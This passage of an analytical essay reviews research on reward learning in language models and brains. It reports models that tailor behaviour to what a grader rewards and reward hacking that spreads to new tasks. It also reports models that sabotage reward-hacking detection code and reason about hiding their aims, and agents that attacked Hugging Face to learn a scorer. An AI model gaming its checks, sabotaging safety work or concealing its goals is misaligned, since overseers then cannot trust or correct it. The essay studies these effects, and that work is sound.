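A growing desire to finish tasks can't explain the larger difference, since it should have raised both figures. Højmark and colleagues also tested matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks in code, where the model had little other reason to care. The late version followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers more often than the early version did, on average across 14 sets of tests. The two versions differed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

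This is strong evidence that RL can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes the grader rewards. It doesn't show a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the models were doing the task in the way they expected the grader to prefer, not abandoning it to raise their score. The test also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some other purpose. The model's reasoning isn't always clear enough to help. OpenAI found that by the end of this kind of training, the reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that researchers couldn't easily tell whether the model thought it was being tested.

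### A habit of exploiting the measure

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. It doesn't require a desire for reward. For example, a student who copies test answers may only want to go home early.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov examined whether reward hacking spreads to new tasks. They used RL to train two language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied programming tasks with exploitable scoring. Both models found the weaknesses without being told about them. After training, they also cheated more often than before in tests they hadn't seen, including a chess game against a strong program.

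The habit of exploiting tasks carried over unevenly. The models did it well when a task resembled their training or had an obvious scoring rule. On other tasks, they often tried only the first trick they came up with, or never looked for a weakness. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, rather than a general drive to maximise reward. They admit that longer or better training might have produced such a drive.

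Højmark and colleagues seem to have found a broader effect in a version of GPT-OSS 120b that other researchers had trained to hack. When they changed its beliefs about the grader, its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. But their tests were about programming, and the model had already learned the grader's preferences from the invented documents, so it didn't have to explore, which the models in the other study did badly.

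In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigation by METR (2026) and Redwood Research found that the most common reason the agents gave for joining was to learn how the scorer worked.

### From cheating to sabotage

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to reward hack could make a model broadly misaligned, meaning that it acted against its developers' intentions in situations unrelated to the original task. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either through invented documents or through its instructions. They then trained it by RL in programming environments that Anthropic used for its real models, choosing ones they knew the model could exploit.

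As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to passing programming exercises, in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its answers.

Ordinary safety training, which rewards good behaviour in conversations, made the model behave well in conversations but not when it acted as an agent. Three other measures worked better: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%.

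Inoculation prompting is especially informative because it changed what the behaviour meant while hardly changing which behaviour the reward reinforced. Someone who bluffs at poker doesn't become a liar in the rest of their life, because bluffing is part of the game. The model had presumably learned from human text that agents that cheat against instructions tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, and RL strengthened that whole pattern. Reward started the change in the model's character, but the direction of that change seems to have been determined by ideas the model learned in pretraining.

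Replications suggest that the change is far from certain. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Most of their models learned to cheat, but wider misalignment was inconsistent. In those that did learn to cheat, the average rate of misaligned behaviour over six tests ranged from about 2% to 15%.

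A single test can make these averages misleading. One model averaged 12.8%, but about 11 of those points came from its 65% score on a test of whether it would frame a colleague. On a standard set of questions about its views, it gave misaligned answers only 2.5% of the time. In two of the four models Golechha and colleagues used, the documents about cheating increased misalignment before any RL, so RL alone doesn't explain the final figures.

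They also found that models trained with a penalty for drifting away from the original model still learned to cheat, but unexpectedly, their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Wider misalignment was lower in these models than in those that reasoned openly about cheating.

Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no wider misalignment using the same six tests. In one experiment, they told the model that cheating was a clear sign of misalignment and that it must never cheat. The model soon went back to cheating, but its character didn't otherwise change. Neither of their models is immune, since both can become broadly misaligned when trained on examples of bad behaviour. One possible explanation is that documents about reward hacking teach a model to treat it as a single trait of a malicious character. Their models weren't trained on such documents and may have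 learned only separate tricks.

Good results after an intervention also don't prove that the misalignment is gone. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment until a particular context triggers it. Similarly, Anthropic's ordinary safety training left the model misaligned when it acted as an agent.

### A fast learner inside a slow one

Reward learning can also give a system abilities that the learning process lacks. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind proposed that this happens in the brain. In their theory, dopamine slowly adjusts the connections of the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, until the activity of its neurons becomes a second, much faster learning system.

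They demonstrated the idea with a network that had a memory. At each step, the network received an observation, its previous action and the reward for that action. A simple model-free algorithm adjusted the network's weights over a long series of related tasks. When the researchers then fixed the weights, the network could still learn new tasks of the same kind by using its memory of recent actions and rewards, much as AdA later did.

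In one simulation, the network chose between two unfamiliar pictures, only one of which brought a reward. It had to guess at first, but after a single result it knew which picture to choose from then on. Monkeys had learned to do the same in Harry Harlow's experiments in the 1940s, after practising with hundreds of pairs of objects. Although a model-free algorithm had trained the network, its choices also looked like a planner's in a version of the two-step game with the prize rooms.

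This doesn't prove that the network plans. In 2015, Thomas Akam and colleagues showed that a player can look like a planner in such games by working out which room is currently better and having a habit for each case. But either strategy is more sophisticated than repeating whatever was just rewarded. The network's speed is also a new property. The training algorithm needed many small adjustments to the weights, while the trained network could change its behaviour after one reward.

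This partly supports Loosemore, since the higher level works differently from the lower one. But the second learner still moves towards whatever earns reward, as the first does, because the first selected it to do so. Unlike Turner's trash-collecting robot, the network also receives its reward as an input and needs it to choose well. Whether a trained system attends to reward therefore depends partly on whether its designers let it observe the reward and whether its tasks make the reward informative.

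### Small circuits and isolated circuits

The experiments with language models show that a model that learns to exploit the measure on some tasks can go on to exploit it on others, and that RL can make a model more sensitive to what its grader rewards. Wider changes in a model's character are possible but depend heavily on how researchers train it. These results count against a general rule that the properties of reward learning don't spread beyond where they began.

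But Loosemore's premise is about small mechanisms, while these experiments trained whole models. In a language model, many of the weights that help it cheat at programming also help it hold a conversation, so training that changes one behavior can change the other. The kitchen robot's grip controller takes in the type of cup and outputs a force. It has no way to represent a colleague or a developer, so it can't learn to deceive one, however badly its designers choose the reward.

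The grip controller's isolation protects the rest of the robot more than its small size does. Golechha and colleagues trained their models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The models could still become misaligned because the added weights act throughout the network.

The brain's dopamine system is also small but not isolated. In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported on 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease, some of whom took drugs that imitate dopamine. Compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour affected 17.1% of those taking the drugs and 6.9% of the others. The drugs reach many parts of the brain, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, so the survey doesn't show that a single learning circuit caused the difference, or that reward becomes a person's overall goal. But it makes it likely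 that what happens in the brain's reward system sometimes affects a person's larger choices.

Loosemore is right that we can't infer a mind's goals from the fact that it contains a small reward-learning circuit. His premise is most plausible when the rest of the system uses the circuit through a fixed interface and doesn't learn from its results, as with the kitchen robot's fixed planner. We would have to examine the connections of a particular circuit in a brain or a machine to find out whether it is isolated in this way, and experiments on whole language models can't tell us that.
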